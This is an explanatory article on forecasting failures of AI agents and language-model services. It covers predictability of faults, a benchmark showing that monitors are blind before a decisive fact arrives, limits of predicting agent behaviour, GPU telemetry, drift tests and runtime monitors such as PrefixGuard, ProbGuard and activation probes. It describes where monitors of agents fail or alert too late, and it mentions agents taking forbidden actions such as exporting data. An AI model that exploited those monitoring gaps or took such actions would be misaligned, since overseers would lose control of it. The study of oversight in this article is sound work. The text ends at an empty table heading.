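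Two small automata show the difference that one recorded event can make. In both, the fare tool runs either its old or its new version, the agent calculates the refund, and the airline pays it. For simplicity, the new version always leads to a wrong refund, which is the fault, and the old version never does. After a correct refund, the system returns to the start for the next customer. Both automata record a payment the same way whether or not the amount is right, but only the first records the version.

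| | First automaton | Second automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Log when the refund is right | old version, calculation, payment | calculation, payment |
| Log when the refund is wrong | new version, calculation, payment | calculation, payment |
| Is the fault predictable? | Yes, as soon as the log records "new version" | No |

In the first automaton, every sequence that ends in "new version" leads to a wrong refund two events later, so n = 2 satisfies the definition. In the second, the log is the same whether a customer is about to get a wrong refund or a correct one, and the system could run forever without a fault, so no value of n works.

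*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) describes how a monitor can apply the test while the system runs. The monitor keeps a list of all the states the system could be in, given the events recorded so far. It can raise an alarm once every state on the list is an indicator state, which is a state from which a fault is certain within a finite number of steps. After the calculation in the second automaton, the list still contains a harmless state, in which the tool used its old version, so the monitor never raises the alarm.

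If customers always complain about wrong refunds, the airline will detect every fault in the second automaton, but too late to prevent it. Control engineers call such a fault diagnosable.

The 2009 definition has no minimum lead time, so an alarm just before the fault is enough. Later work adds a minimum. *Interval Predictability in Discrete Event Systems* (2015) requires the alarm to come between i and j observations before the fault. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) requires a warning to be possible k observations ahead. The first automaton passes for k = 2, counting the payment itself, but fails for k = 3, because three observations before the fault the tool hasn't yet chosen a version. Jéron, Marchand and colleagues extend the idea from a single fault to a pattern of events in *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems*. This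 would suit agents that can cause harm through a combination of individually harmless actions, such as reading a customer's passport number and then writing to an outside address.

This definition requires certainty, which is a demanding standard. In the airline's original figures, half of the runs with the new version go well, so the wrong refunds would count as unpredictable even if the log recorded the version at step one. A 50% risk would still be worth acting on. The definition also ignores how common each path is, so a system fails it if even one harmless sequence in a million looks like the start of a fault. In such a system, TV could be close to 1, and a monitor that was allowed a few mistakes would do very well.

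The test also requires a complete model of the system. With one, engineers could use the test to decide which events to log before they build anything, and the algorithm in the 2015 paper takes only quadratic time. Nobody has a complete model of an agent that reads free text and calls other companies' software. Automata learned from past runs, such as those that PrefixGuard produces, attach an estimated risk to each state, but these estimates don't guarantee that a fault will follow.

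### Before the decisive fact arrives

Some failures have an identifiable step before which no warning was possible. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) builds a benchmark around this step. Each task has two versions with the same instructions, tools and random seed. The versions differ in one fact, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket, that determines whether the agent is allowed to take a critical action, such as exporting data. This step, called the reveal, is the first at which the agent receives different information in the two versions.

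Their lemma is that no monitor can do better than chance before the reveal. Until then, the two versions produce the same distribution of everything a monitor could read, including the model's internal activations, which can depend only on what the agent has received and written so far. The lemma is therefore the total-variation bound with TV = 0. In the tests, the AUROC before the reveal was between 0.48 and 0.51.

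After the reveal, a warning is possible but may not be accurate. A predictor based on the agent's activations forecast a later violation with an AUROC of 0.58 when the agent had just read the decisive fact, and 0.94 when it had finished reasoning about an action but had not yet written the tool call. These figures come from different comparisons, so they are only roughly comparable. The early forecast may be weaker because the agent had not settled on an action when it read the fact. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same context can lead to a violation in one run and not in another. By the time the forecast is good, the violation is one tool call away. Software can still block the call, but a person who checks alerts every few minutes would be too late.

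The lemma depends on the matched design. "Chance" refers to telling the forbidden version from the permitted one, not to predicting which runs of the forbidden version will end in a violation. Suppose half of all runs start with a careless plan, and that in the forbidden version 20% of careless runs and 2% of careful runs end in a violation. A monitor that flags careless plans can't distinguish the two versions, because careless plans are equally common in both. Within the forbidden version, though, it flags 91% of the runs that will end in a violation before the agent has seen the fact, with a false-alarm rate of 45% and a balanced accuracy of 0.73.

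Deployed agents also rarely face such well-matched cases. If forbidden exports tend to come from new accounts, the account's age is a proxy for the missing fact, and a monitor can use it from the first step. The lemma applies only to a monitor that has no more information than the agent, so one that could look up the ticket's status itself would not have to wait for the reveal.

### An agent in changed conditions

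A company may also want to predict, before any run starts, how an agent will act in conditions where nobody has observed it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how far records of past behaviour make this possible. They assume the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, its internal picture of what causes what. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision were correct in the environment where people observed it. The observers know every decision and result from that environment but can't look inside the agent.

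An agent is weakly predictable if the observers can rule out at least one decision. They can do this only when another decision looks better to the agent under every world model that fits the records. If they can rule out all decisions but one, the agent is strongly predictable.

Different world models can fit the same records. In an example by Bellot and colleagues, an agent chooses between two treatments, and observers want to predict which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain value. Under one world model, the first treatment would work for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%, while under another the figures are 80% and 40%. Both models imply the same results for the patients already treated, so observers could not tell which treatment the agent would choose, even with unlimited records.

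In that example the observers know exactly what is changing, so they can sometimes rule out a decision. This is easier if the new condition was already common in the records. The main negative result is that the observers can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain, when the agent learns that its environment has changed but not how. Given any two decisions, either one could be better by as much as the utility scale allows under some world model that fits the records.

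This worst-case result covers every world model that fits the records, however odd, without assuming that all are equally likely. A forecaster who predicts that the agent will carry on as before may usually be right, but the records can't guarantee that it will. A guarantee matters most when the decision to rule out is dangerous.

Some knowledge of the new conditions can help, although not always enough. Bellot and colleagues prove that data on the inputs the agent will receive under those conditions can make it possible to rule out decisions. But when they apply this to the medical agent and assume that the share of patients with high blood pressure rises from 40% to 90%, their bounds rule out neither treatment. Records from several environments and some knowledge of what causes what also narrow the range of possible world models.

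More realistic assumptions have the opposite effect. In the blood-pressure example, the records imply that the agent rates the second treatment at most 0.4 below the first, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent's beliefs may be slightly wrong, by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, this limit rises to 0.55. The limit also rises if the agent pursues a goal that only resembles the one its developers measure. If there is no known link between the two goals, the records set no limit.

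The result applies to an agent that has information about the change. In the airline's case, nobody tells the agent that the fare tool has a new version, so it keeps calculating refunds from the fare. Its next action is easy to predict, but it is harder to predict whether the customer will get the right amount.

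## Forecasting trouble in a running service from telemetry and drift

The airline's rebooking agent runs day and night and depends on servers, on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the language model, and on outside tools such as the fare lookup. If a machine breaks, requests fail or slow down. The agent's answers can also get worse while the machines work perfectly. Engineers can forecast some breakdowns from telemetry, the stream of measurements showing how the machines are running. Worsening answers are harder to forecast because operators often learn which answers were wrong only weeks later.

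### From a window of telemetry to an alarm

Computer engineers call forecasting breakdowns with a monitor "online failure prediction." Later work still uses the timing scheme from a 2010 survey by Salfner, Lenk and Malek. At time t, the predictor reads the latest window of telemetry and estimates the chance of a failure between t + a and t + a + b. The gap a leaves time to act, and b is the length of the forecast period, so the horizon is a + b. The method depends on precursors, changes in telemetry that come before a failure, such as shrinking free memory.

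Dória and Campos (2026), in *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, built such a predictor for the Linux operating system, with a and b both set to five seconds. Natural failures are too rare to learn from, so they used a public dataset whose creators had planted programming errors in the core of a running system and recorded 371 metrics every second. The predictor works as follows:

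1. Healthy runs supply a normal average and standard deviation for each metric.
2. For each of five kinds of failure, the researchers choose a short list of metrics that stand out under three different methods of selection.
3. Every second, the predictor calculates how many standard deviations each chosen metric is from its normal average. It takes a weighted average of these distances for each kind of failure, and the largest of the five averages is the risk score.
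4. If the score stays above a threshold for five seconds, the predictor raises an alarm. The threshold is the level that scores in healthy runs exceed only 0.5% of the time.

Dória and Campos developed the predictor on a processor-heavy workload, then tested it on a disk-heavy one and a memory-heavy one. They recalculated the normal averages and the threshold from healthy runs of the new workloads but changed nothing else. The predictor caught 41 of 45 failures on the disk workload and 47 of 50 on the memory workload, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. The median warning came 43 seconds before failure on the disk workload and 83 seconds before failure on the memory workload.

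How early a warning can come depends on the kind of failure. On the original workload, signs of instability typically appeared 215 seconds before a processor-related failure but only 38 seconds before the system froze. Software could save its work in 38 seconds, but an engineer would have little time to respond.

These results probably make the method look better than it is. All the failures came from planted errors on a single machine. The false-alarm rate counts only runs without a planted error. The development data also included 146 runs in which a planted error caused no failure, and these are probably the hardest to tell from runs that fail. Each run lasted only ten minutes. If 0.9% of healthy ten-minute periods set off an alarm, one server would produce about 1.3 false alarms a day, and a thousand servers would produce about 1,300.

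The predictor was much worse at identifying the kind of failure than at warning that one was coming. It identified the right kind for 34% of the failures it caught on the disk workload and 47% on the memory workload. When Dória and Campos left one kind of failure out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, all 42 diagnoses were wrong. Engineers may therefore get a valid warning with a misleading diagnosis.

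### Failures with and without precursors on GPU clusters

A large AI model may run on thousands of GPUs that work in step, so one faulty GPU can stop the whole job. Warning signs precede some types of GPU fault much more often than others.

In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), Sun, Zhu and colleagues studied repair tickets and telemetry from a ByteDance GPU cluster. Much of the telemetry reflects a GPU's workload rather than its health. For example, a busy GPU gets hot. Their system, Falcon, therefore compares each GPU with others in the same machine that are working on the same task. A separate classifier for each type of fault estimates the chance of a repair ticket in the next six hours. Falcon raises an alert only if enough of the latest estimates exceed a threshold, and then suppresses repeat alerts for a while. In the tests, a failure counted as caught if Falcon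 raised an alert in the 48 hours before the ticket.

| Type of fault | Recall | Precision | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 80% | 63% | 23 hours |
| Unknown power error | 70% | 22% | 36 hours |
| Failure to replace bad memory rows | 42% | 61% | 22 hours |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 33% | 67% | 17 hours |

Falcon caught 32 of 57 failures, or 56%, based on counts calculated from the published rates. The groups are small, and the 33% in the last row is two failures out of six.

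The other 44% may still have had precursors. In the same tests, a recurrent neural network caught 48 of the 57, but its median lead times were under three hours and its precision ranged from 8% to 53%. Some of Falcon's misses therefore result from limiting false alarms. The rule for raising alerts also affects recall and precision. When Sun and colleagues stopped requiring several high scores before an alert, recall for the faulty memory rows rose from 42% to 69%, but precision fell from 61% to 29%.

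The predictable share of all GPU failures is probably lower, because Sun and colleagues chose these four types partly for their plausible precursors. None of the four is a software fault, and software faults made up 46% of all tickets. ByteDance then ran a more cautious version of Falcon for a month on more than 10,000 GPUs, looking only for cases in which a GPU fails to replace bad memory rows. Engineers confirmed 40 of its 50 alerts. ByteDance keeps the total number of such failures confidential, so outsiders can't work out how many the system missed.

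Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days of language model training on a smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, where there was less warning of failures. Lablup, an infrastructure company, counted 21 failures, and in 10 of them an error code from the GPU's driver identified both the machine and the time. For each of the 10, Lablup compared the failed machine with the others running the same job. It found no single metric that gave advance warning across all 10. The strongest signal differed even between two failures of the same type on the same machine. In the examples that the report plots, the metrics jump at the moment of the error, which helps with detection but not prediction.

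One GPU in that cluster did show signs of trouble weeks in advance, but it never produced an error code. GPUs replace faulty rows of memory with spare ones, and this one replaced 254 rows in 55 days. The count began to climb steeply about three weeks before engineers removed the GPU, which had disappeared from its host machine. According to Lablup, the manufacturer NVIDIA advises that operators can ignore memory errors that the hardware corrects itself. An engineer following that advice would have had no reason to act on the rising count in the telemetry.

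Some failures give almost no warning in the usual measurements. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied a computing centre in Göttingen where GPUs sometimes "fall off the bus", meaning that the rest of the machine can no longer reach them. The centre's catalogue lists 69 GPU incidents, 24 of them under this name. In the five such cases with complete telemetry, temperature, power and similar readings gave little or no stable warning. The main signal was that the GPU's readings disappeared, and by then it had already failed. An alarm for missing readings is still useful, because in one case the centre's regular health check took many hours to detect the failure.

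### Outages of language-model services

Outages of public AI services have become more frequent, judging by user reports. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes how the internet-measurement company Ookla analyzed 3.7 million problem reports from US users. Ookla counted a disruption day when a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. It found six such days across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Anthropic's Claude. If each median covers the whole period, growth in the number of users would explain part of the rise, because more users file more reports of the same fault.

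User reports also reveal little about causes, since a failed prompt, a login loop and a stalled agent task may have different root causes (IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, 2026). *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the engine that runs the model, and operations. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* found that ChatGPT's failures were less frequent than Claude's but took longer to resolve. Such studies count and classify outages, but this is not enough to estimate what share of them had precursors.

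*FailureAtlas* (2026) divides failures of language-model services into loud and silent ones, which helps explain which failures telemetry can reveal. Loud failures produce crashes, timeouts or error codes. For example, a burst of long requests can use up the memory a model needs to keep track of its context, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that the resulting errors appear within seconds. Memory use and the length of the request queue may well climb first, so this kind of outage could have a warning sign.

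In a silent failure, the service returns the standard code for success and passes every health check, but the content is wrong. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that companies hosting open models sometimes send even an outright error message with a success code. If the airline took its labels from these codes, it would train its predictor to treat such failures as successes.

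### A drift test on the inputs

The fare tool fails silently when it leaves out taxes, and the airline finds out only when customers complain. Until they know the true outcomes, many operators watch for input drift, a change in what the system receives.

A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Sun and colleagues also used to find metrics that look different before a failure. It takes n values of one input from a reference period and m values from a recent one. For every possible value x, it compares the share of each sample that is no larger than x. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. If both samples come from the same distribution and all values are independent, D exceeds

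1.36 × √((n + m) / (nm))

in only about 5% of tests, provided that the samples are reasonably large.

With 1,000 runs in each sample, this limit is 0.061. If the share of runs with a long context rises from 20% to 50%, then 80% of the old runs and 50% of the new ones fall below the length that separates short contexts from long ones. The gap of 0.30 exceeds the limit, so the test raises an alarm.

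The alarm means only that the inputs have changed. With a million runs in each sample, the limit drops to 0.0019, so a rise in long contexts from 20% to 20.3% would trigger the alarm, although it raises the rate of wrong refunds by only 0.02 percentage points. A team that ran the test every day at the 5% level would get about 18 false alarms a year for each input it watched. Real services are likely to produce more, because consecutive requests often resemble one another. Pan and colleagues warn that such dependence undermines the usual statistical assumptions when engineers apply change detection to streaming data.

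### Two ways to estimate accuracy without outcomes

Operators usually care more about whether the answers are getting worse than about whether the inputs have changed. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) estimates the expected failure rate by averaging the calibrated risk of failure for every new run. It can also estimate how well an alert rule is working. For example, a flagged run with a risk of 14% adds 0.14 to the expected number of correct alerts and 0.86 to the expected number of false alarms, while an unflagged run with a risk of 6.8% adds 0.068 to the expected number of missed failures.

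In the original example, the airline's monitor assigns a failure risk of 14% to long-context runs and 6.8% to short-context runs. When half of 10,000 runs have a long context, CBPE predicts 5,000 × 0.14 + 5,000 × 0.068 = 1,040 failures. The forecast and true failure rates both rise from 8.2% to 10.4%. CBPE also correctly estimates that flagging every long-context run now catches 67% of failures, up from 34%.

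CBPE assumes that the monitor is still calibrated on the new runs. This holds under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs has changed but runs with the same measured inputs fail as often as they used to.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates the failure rate of new runs from a confidence score, which does not have to be calibrated. It uses old runs with known outcomes to find the threshold at which the share of runs with lower confidence equals the share that failed. The estimated failure rate is then the share of new runs below that threshold. ATC assumes that this share still matches the failure rate after conditions change.

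For the airline, we can take the confidence in a refund to be one minus its risk, which is 86% for long contexts and 93.2% for short ones. Since 824 of the 10,000 old runs failed, ATC has to set its threshold so that 824 runs fall below it. These all come from the 2,000 long-context runs, which have the same score, so ATC has to pick 41.2% of the long-context runs at random. When 5,000 of 10,000 new runs have long contexts, ATC puts 41.2% of those 5,000 below the threshold and estimates a failure rate of 20.6%, about twice the true rate.

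The error arises because ATC treats the least confident runs as the ones that fail, but 544 of the 824 failures had a short context. A score with only two values is a hard test for the method. The estimate could be much closer with a finely graded score that ranked most failures lowest.

### When the hidden change spreads

Now suppose that long contexts stay at 20% of runs, but the company that runs the fare tool extends its new version from 10% of requests to 40%. Half of the runs with the new version still end in a wrong refund. The other 60% of runs fail 3.6% of the time, the weighted average of 10% for long contexts and 2% for short ones. The overall failure rate is therefore 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 3.6% ≈ 22.2%.

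| | Before | Long contexts rise to 50% | New tool version spreads to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the drift test | none | 0.30 | none |
| CBPE estimate of failures | 8.2% | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| ATC estimate of failures | 8.2% | 20.6% | 8.2% |
| True failure rate | 8.2% | 10.4% | 22.2% |

Nothing the airline measures has changed, apart from random variation between samples, so the drift test raises no alarm and both estimates remain at 8.2%. Yet 1,392 more customers in every 10,000 get a wrong refund. The monitor is no longer calibrated, because long-context runs now fail 26% of the time and short-context runs 21%.

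If the monitor flags every long-context run, the share of failures it catches falls from 34% to 23%, while the share of its alerts that are right rises from 14% to 26%. The airline might conclude that the monitor has improved, because staff who check the alerts find that a larger share are right.

### Why no method can detect the change from inputs alone

A better drift test or estimator would not help. In a normal week the new version handles 10% of requests, and in a bad week it handles 40%. In both weeks the airline has the same labelled past runs, and the measured inputs of the new runs have the same distribution. Any method that uses only these data will therefore behave the same way in both weeks, apart from chance. If it raises an alarm in 5% of normal weeks, it raises one in only 5% of bad weeks.

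The same reasoning limits any estimate of the failure rate. The true rates in the normal week and the bad week are 13.9 percentage points apart, so any number a method produces has errors for the two weeks that add up to at least 13.9 points. Its average error must therefore be at least about 7 points in at least one of the weeks, even with unlimited runs.

The argument applies beyond fare tools. If the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, no method can detect the change without labels or a further assumption. Without either, the inputs are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100%.

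The choice of assumption can matter more than the data. Suppose the share of long contexts rises slightly, from 20% to 22%. Under covariate shift, the failure rate is now 8.4%. Another common assumption, label shift, is that the failure rate has changed but failures and successes each look the same as before. Originally, 34.0% of failures and 18.7% of successes had a long context. If those two figures stay the same, the failure rate must be 21.4% for the overall share to reach 22%. The inputs are the same under both assumptions, so they can't be used to tell which is correct. When the new tool version spreads, both assumptions are false, and both give an estimate of 8.2%.

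A proxy for the hidden cause improves the alarm more than the estimate. If the airline also logs slow replies, which occur in 80% of runs with the new version and 10% of the others, their share rises from 17% to 38% as the new version spreads. A drift test would easily detect this. But a CBPE estimate based on context length and slow replies would rise only to 12.6%, capturing 31% of the true increase. This proxy recovered the same share of predictive power in the original example. The estimate falls short because the monitor learned the risk associated with a slow reply when most slow replies came from the old version.

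### Detectors that need no failure labels

Some detectors nevertheless work without failure labels from the system they watch. When Dória and Campos moved their Linux predictor to new workloads, it used only healthy runs from those workloads and caught 91% and 94% of failures. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the predictor assumes that a failing machine's telemetry looks different from a healthy one's. That assumption is reasonable for a server running out of memory but false for a fare tool that returns plausible prices without tax.

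Even with this assumption, the results depend on the detector. Dória and Campos also tried forecasting each metric and raising an alarm when the readings strayed from the forecast. This caught 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. An alarm based on general instability gave 170 to 180 seconds of warning but caught only 27% to 32% of failures.

Bidollahkhani and colleagues used no failure labels. They used an algorithm called Isolation Forest to score how unusual each set of readings was, and limited its alerts to 1% of time windows. With GPU readings alone, the first alert came an average of 20 minutes before an event, with a median of zero. Adding signs of trouble in the monitoring system itself, such as slow or missing readings, raised the average to 70 minutes and the median to 15.

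These lead times are weaker evidence than they appear, because Bidollahkhani and colleagues had no exact failure times and had to define an event as a period of unusually strong drift in temperature readings. The detector therefore gave early warning of unusual temperatures, which may not lead to a failure. The definition also excludes the GPUs that fall off the bus, since their temperatures often stay normal.

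### Finding out about outcomes sooner

The impossibility result applies to methods without labels, so the most direct remedy is to get labels. Delayed labels eventually reveal the change in the fare tool, but wrong refunds accumulate in the meantime. If the airline handles 10,000 refunds a week and complaints take four weeks to arrive, about 5,600 more customers will have received a wrong refund by then than at the earlier error rate.

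The airline can detect an increase in wrong refunds before all the complaints arrive. Suppose a tenth of the customers who get a wrong refund complain within a week. Early complaints would then rise from about 82 to 222 per 10,000 refunds, far beyond normal variation. This method works only if the share of customers who complain quickly stays roughly constant. If the airline moved its complaint form to a page that few people find, early complaints could fall while wrong refunds increased.

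A small labelled sample avoids this problem. If staff checked 100 randomly chosen refunds a week and set off an alarm at 15 or more errors, they would detect the jump to 22.2% in 97% of the weeks in which the new version was this common, and raise a false alarm in 1.7% of normal weeks. But they would need a correct source of tax information, because checking refunds against the fare tool's reply would repeat its mistake.

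When operators can't establish the true outcome quickly, they can track a proxy that tends to accompany failure and arrives sooner, such as support requests. Zhang, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Capability Benchmarks*, used more than 33,000 support cases about seven families of language models on Google Cloud. For each model and month, they turned the case records into 75 numbers, such as how severe the problems were and how long they took to resolve, without reading the text of any case. To predict how a model would do, they looked up other models with similar records.

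This method explained 81% of the variance in the rate of bug reports, but most of the cases were routine requests for a larger usage quota. When the researchers kept only the 16% that were technical, the figure fell to 44%. The share of variance explained for escalations (cases passed on to engineers) rose from 3% to 59%. How predictable a proxy looks can therefore depend on which cases are in the data.

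The method appears to place a model among its neighbours using support cases from the month it predicts, so its results are closer to estimates of the present than to forecasts. It still made at least one useful prediction. In January 2026, the most common problem with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, changed from quota requests to errors caused by too many requests. The method anticipated this because two newer Gemini models had already shown the same pattern, but an average over the model's own family did not predict the change.

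## Predicting that an agent's run will fail before it ends

Complaints and spot checks can show the airline that more refunds are going wrong, but not which refund will go wrong next. To stop a particular bad refund, the airline's software has to score each run while the agent is still working.

### How PrefixGuard scores a run

PrefixGuard is the monitor for which Huang and colleagues derived the AUPRC ceiling. After each step of a run, it updates its estimate of the risk that the run will soon end in failure:

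1. It copies the step into a record with seven fields: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. Agents write their logs in many formats, so before training a language model looks at twelve sample steps and proposes how to fill the fields. This mapping then stays fixed, and no language model runs during monitoring.
2. It converts the record into 4,096 numbers that represent words and pairs of words, with more weight on those that are rare in other records.
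3. A small neural network assigns the step to one of 16 event labels (32 on the largest benchmark), in the form of probabilities. Nobody defines these labels. Training groups the steps in whatever way helps to predict failure.
4. A recurrent network, which keeps a running numerical summary of the earlier steps, updates that summary with the new event and calculates a risk between 0 and 1.

Because of the summary, the same event can add different amounts of risk at different points in a run. A failed fare lookup might add little risk the first time and a lot after three failures in a row.

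Training requires only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to find the step where a run went wrong. The researchers choose a horizon of H steps and label a prefix positive if its run failed and at most H steps remained. With H = 3, a failed run of ten steps has four positive prefixes, those ending after steps 7, 8, 9 and 10. Its first six prefixes are negative, as are all prefixes of successful runs. If the fatal mistake came at step 2, these labels still train the network to predict a low risk until step 7.

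The alert threshold has to account for how many times the monitor scores each run. If every step of a successful run had a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a ten-step run would have a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). PrefixGuard therefore takes the highest score from each run in a separate set of successful runs and sets the threshold so that no more than 10% of these peaks exceed it. For WebArena, a set of browser tasks, the current version had 136 such runs. Its threshold is just above the 124th-lowest peak, so 12 of the 136 would have raised an alert. On average, the false-alarm rate on new runs then stays within 10%, provided they come from the same conditions.

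### High scores and late alerts

Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on WebArena, τ²-Bench, SkillsBench (mostly coding) and TerminalBench (work on a command line). In the May 2026 version of the paper, with a three-step horizon, the best monitors reached these scores:

| | AUPRC | Base rate of targets |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.900 | 0.363 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.710 | 0.089 |
| SkillsBench | 0.533 | 0.092 |
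| TerminalBench | 0.557 | 0.070 |

The monitor had its highest AUPRC on WebArena, but its alerts there were almost useless for stopping a run early. With false alarms capped at 10%, it raised an alert in 29% of failed runs, but only 0.7% of failed runs had an alert with more than three steps left. On TerminalBench, where the AUPRC was much lower, 18% of failed runs had an alert that early.

This is partly because WebArena runs in that version averaged only 8.6 steps and 92% of them failed. A monitor could get a high AUPRC on these runs largely by recognising that a run was close to its end, since nearly all runs at that point were failing. The high failure rate also inflates the precision. About 97% of the runs that triggered an alert went on to fail, but so would about 92% of runs picked at random.

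### Horizon, lead time and recall

The September 2026 version changed the data and the definitions, so its results are not comparable with those from May. The WebArena data grew from 4,427 runs to 6,047, including some by newer agents, and the share of successful runs rose from 8% to 22%. Recall now means the share of failed runs in which an alert came before the last step, even if only one step before.

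Huang and colleagues trained separate PrefixGuard monitors for 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon and compared them with four older methods. One was a recurrent network that used only the name and status of each tool call, and the other three looked for unusual sequences of events. Averaged over the horizons, PrefixGuard's AUPRC beat the best older method's by 12.0 to 21.9 points, depending on the benchmark. Its average recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench, and it raised alerts earlier than the older methods did.

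High recall alone is not impressive, because a method can achieve it while detecting failures late. Principal component analysis, one of the older methods, caught essentially every failure on three of the benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left on average.

The horizon strongly affects how early PrefixGuard raises an alert. In the table, lead time is the share of the run left at the first alert, averaged over all failed runs, counting those the monitor missed as 0.

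| Benchmark | Horizon | Recall | Lead time | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| | whole run | 65.7% | 40.1% | 9.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| | whole run | 87.8% | 55.3% | 10.8% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74.1% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| | whole run | 69.6% | 56.0% | 10.1% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96.4% | 22.4% | 9.5% |
| | whole run | 87.9% | 62.3% | 10.9% |

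On three of the benchmarks, extending the horizon to the whole run gave much earlier alerts but missed more failures. For a τ²-Bench run of average length (15.5 steps), lead time rose from about 2.6 steps to 8.6, while recall fell by 12 points. This is probably because a longer horizon turns early prefixes into targets, even though many of them look like the start of a successful run. The monitor has to score some of these highly too, so its scores distinguish fewer failures from successful runs. On WebArena, however, both recall and lead time improved.

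How early a monitor should predict a failure depends on how the failure will be handled. Software that can block a wrong refund at the last moment needs high recall but very little lead time. A person who has to read the conversation and take over needs several steps' notice, even if predicting that early means the monitor misses one failure in eight.

The longest lead times may be partly misleading. Every test task also appears in the training data, so an early alert may be a response to a task that was hard in training rather than to signs that the current run is going wrong. Huang and colleagues haven't measured performance on new tasks or new agents.

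The false-alarm rate also stayed only roughly within its budget. On τ²-Bench, it exceeded 10% at every horizon in all three training runs, reaching an average of 13.1% at a horizon of five steps. But these results all come from the same calibration and test runs, so one unlucky split of the data could account for much of the excess.

### Calculating the chance of an unsafe state

PrefixGuard learns from runs that failed, whatever the reason. A company that wants to prevent one specific kind of harm can instead describe that harm and calculate how likely the agent's run is to lead to it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Experts choose a few yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, and the experts mark some states as unsafe.

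ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. For example, if the stove came on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, ProbGuard estimates the probability of that move as about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold.

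The airline could build a chain with three states. In state A, the agent has a confirmed fare. In state B, the fare tool has returned an error and the agent is working from an old fare. State C, a wrong refund, is unsafe, and the chain never leaves it. Suppose past runs give these probabilities:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: confirmed fare | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B: old fare | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
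| C: wrong refund | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let aₙ and bₙ be the probabilities of reaching C within n steps from A and from B. Both are 0 for n = 0. After that, each probability follows from where the next step could lead:

aₙ₊₁ = 0.9aₙ + 0.1bₙ

bₙ₊₁ = 0.5aₙ + 0.3bₙ + 0.2

| Steps ahead | Risk from A | Risk from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 26% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 28.8% |
| 10 | 20.4% | 40.9% |

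If the airline looks three steps ahead and requires at least a 90% chance of staying safe, the monitor raises an alert in state B but not in state A. If it looks ten steps ahead with the same threshold, even a normal run triggers an alert. With no limit on the number of steps, the risk from either state would be 100%, because this chain has no state for a finished run. A usable chain therefore needs either a step limit or a safe final state.

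Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in two domains. In a driving simulator, whose software does not use a language model, it warned of collisions or traffic violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter ones. The threshold made a large difference in some scenarios. In one, raising the required chance of staying safe from 30% to 70% increased the average warning from 0.01 to 15.15 seconds. For household agents run by a language model, adding a warning to the agent's prompt cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents completed 80% as many tasks as before. Halting the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but fewer tasks were completed than with the prompt warning.

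The method can in principle guarantee that its estimated probabilities are close to the true ones, but the guarantee requires far more data than the 30 runs per scenario used in the driving tests. It also assumes that the chosen states capture everything that affects the next step. In the airline's chain, state A covers runs with both the old and the new fare tool, so the chain assigns them the same risk.

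PrefixGuard gives a measured example of this problem. Huang and colleagues also converted their networks into small automata, which kept about 91% of the AUPRC and let engineers follow a run from state to state. In one state of the τ²-Bench automaton, the average risk of failure within three steps was 13.8%. They then added a rule requiring a lookup between any two changes the agent makes. Runs in that state had a risk of 9.8% if the agent was free to make another change, 15.8% if it still owed a lookup, and 30.8% if it had already broken the rule. Adding the rule raised the automaton's AUPRC from 0.457 to 0.510.

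### Reading the model's activations

Some monitors use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe, a small classifier trained on these numbers, can estimate the risk of failure before the agent writes its next action. It adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

Probes often have a high AUROC, but an operator who can tolerate few false alarms may still get few useful alerts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds on one group of cases and counted how many harmful or otherwise relevant cases the monitors caught in another. The first two rows below are for monitors that combined activations with the visible text, and the last two are for monitors that used activations alone.

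| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall at a 5% budget | Recall at a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
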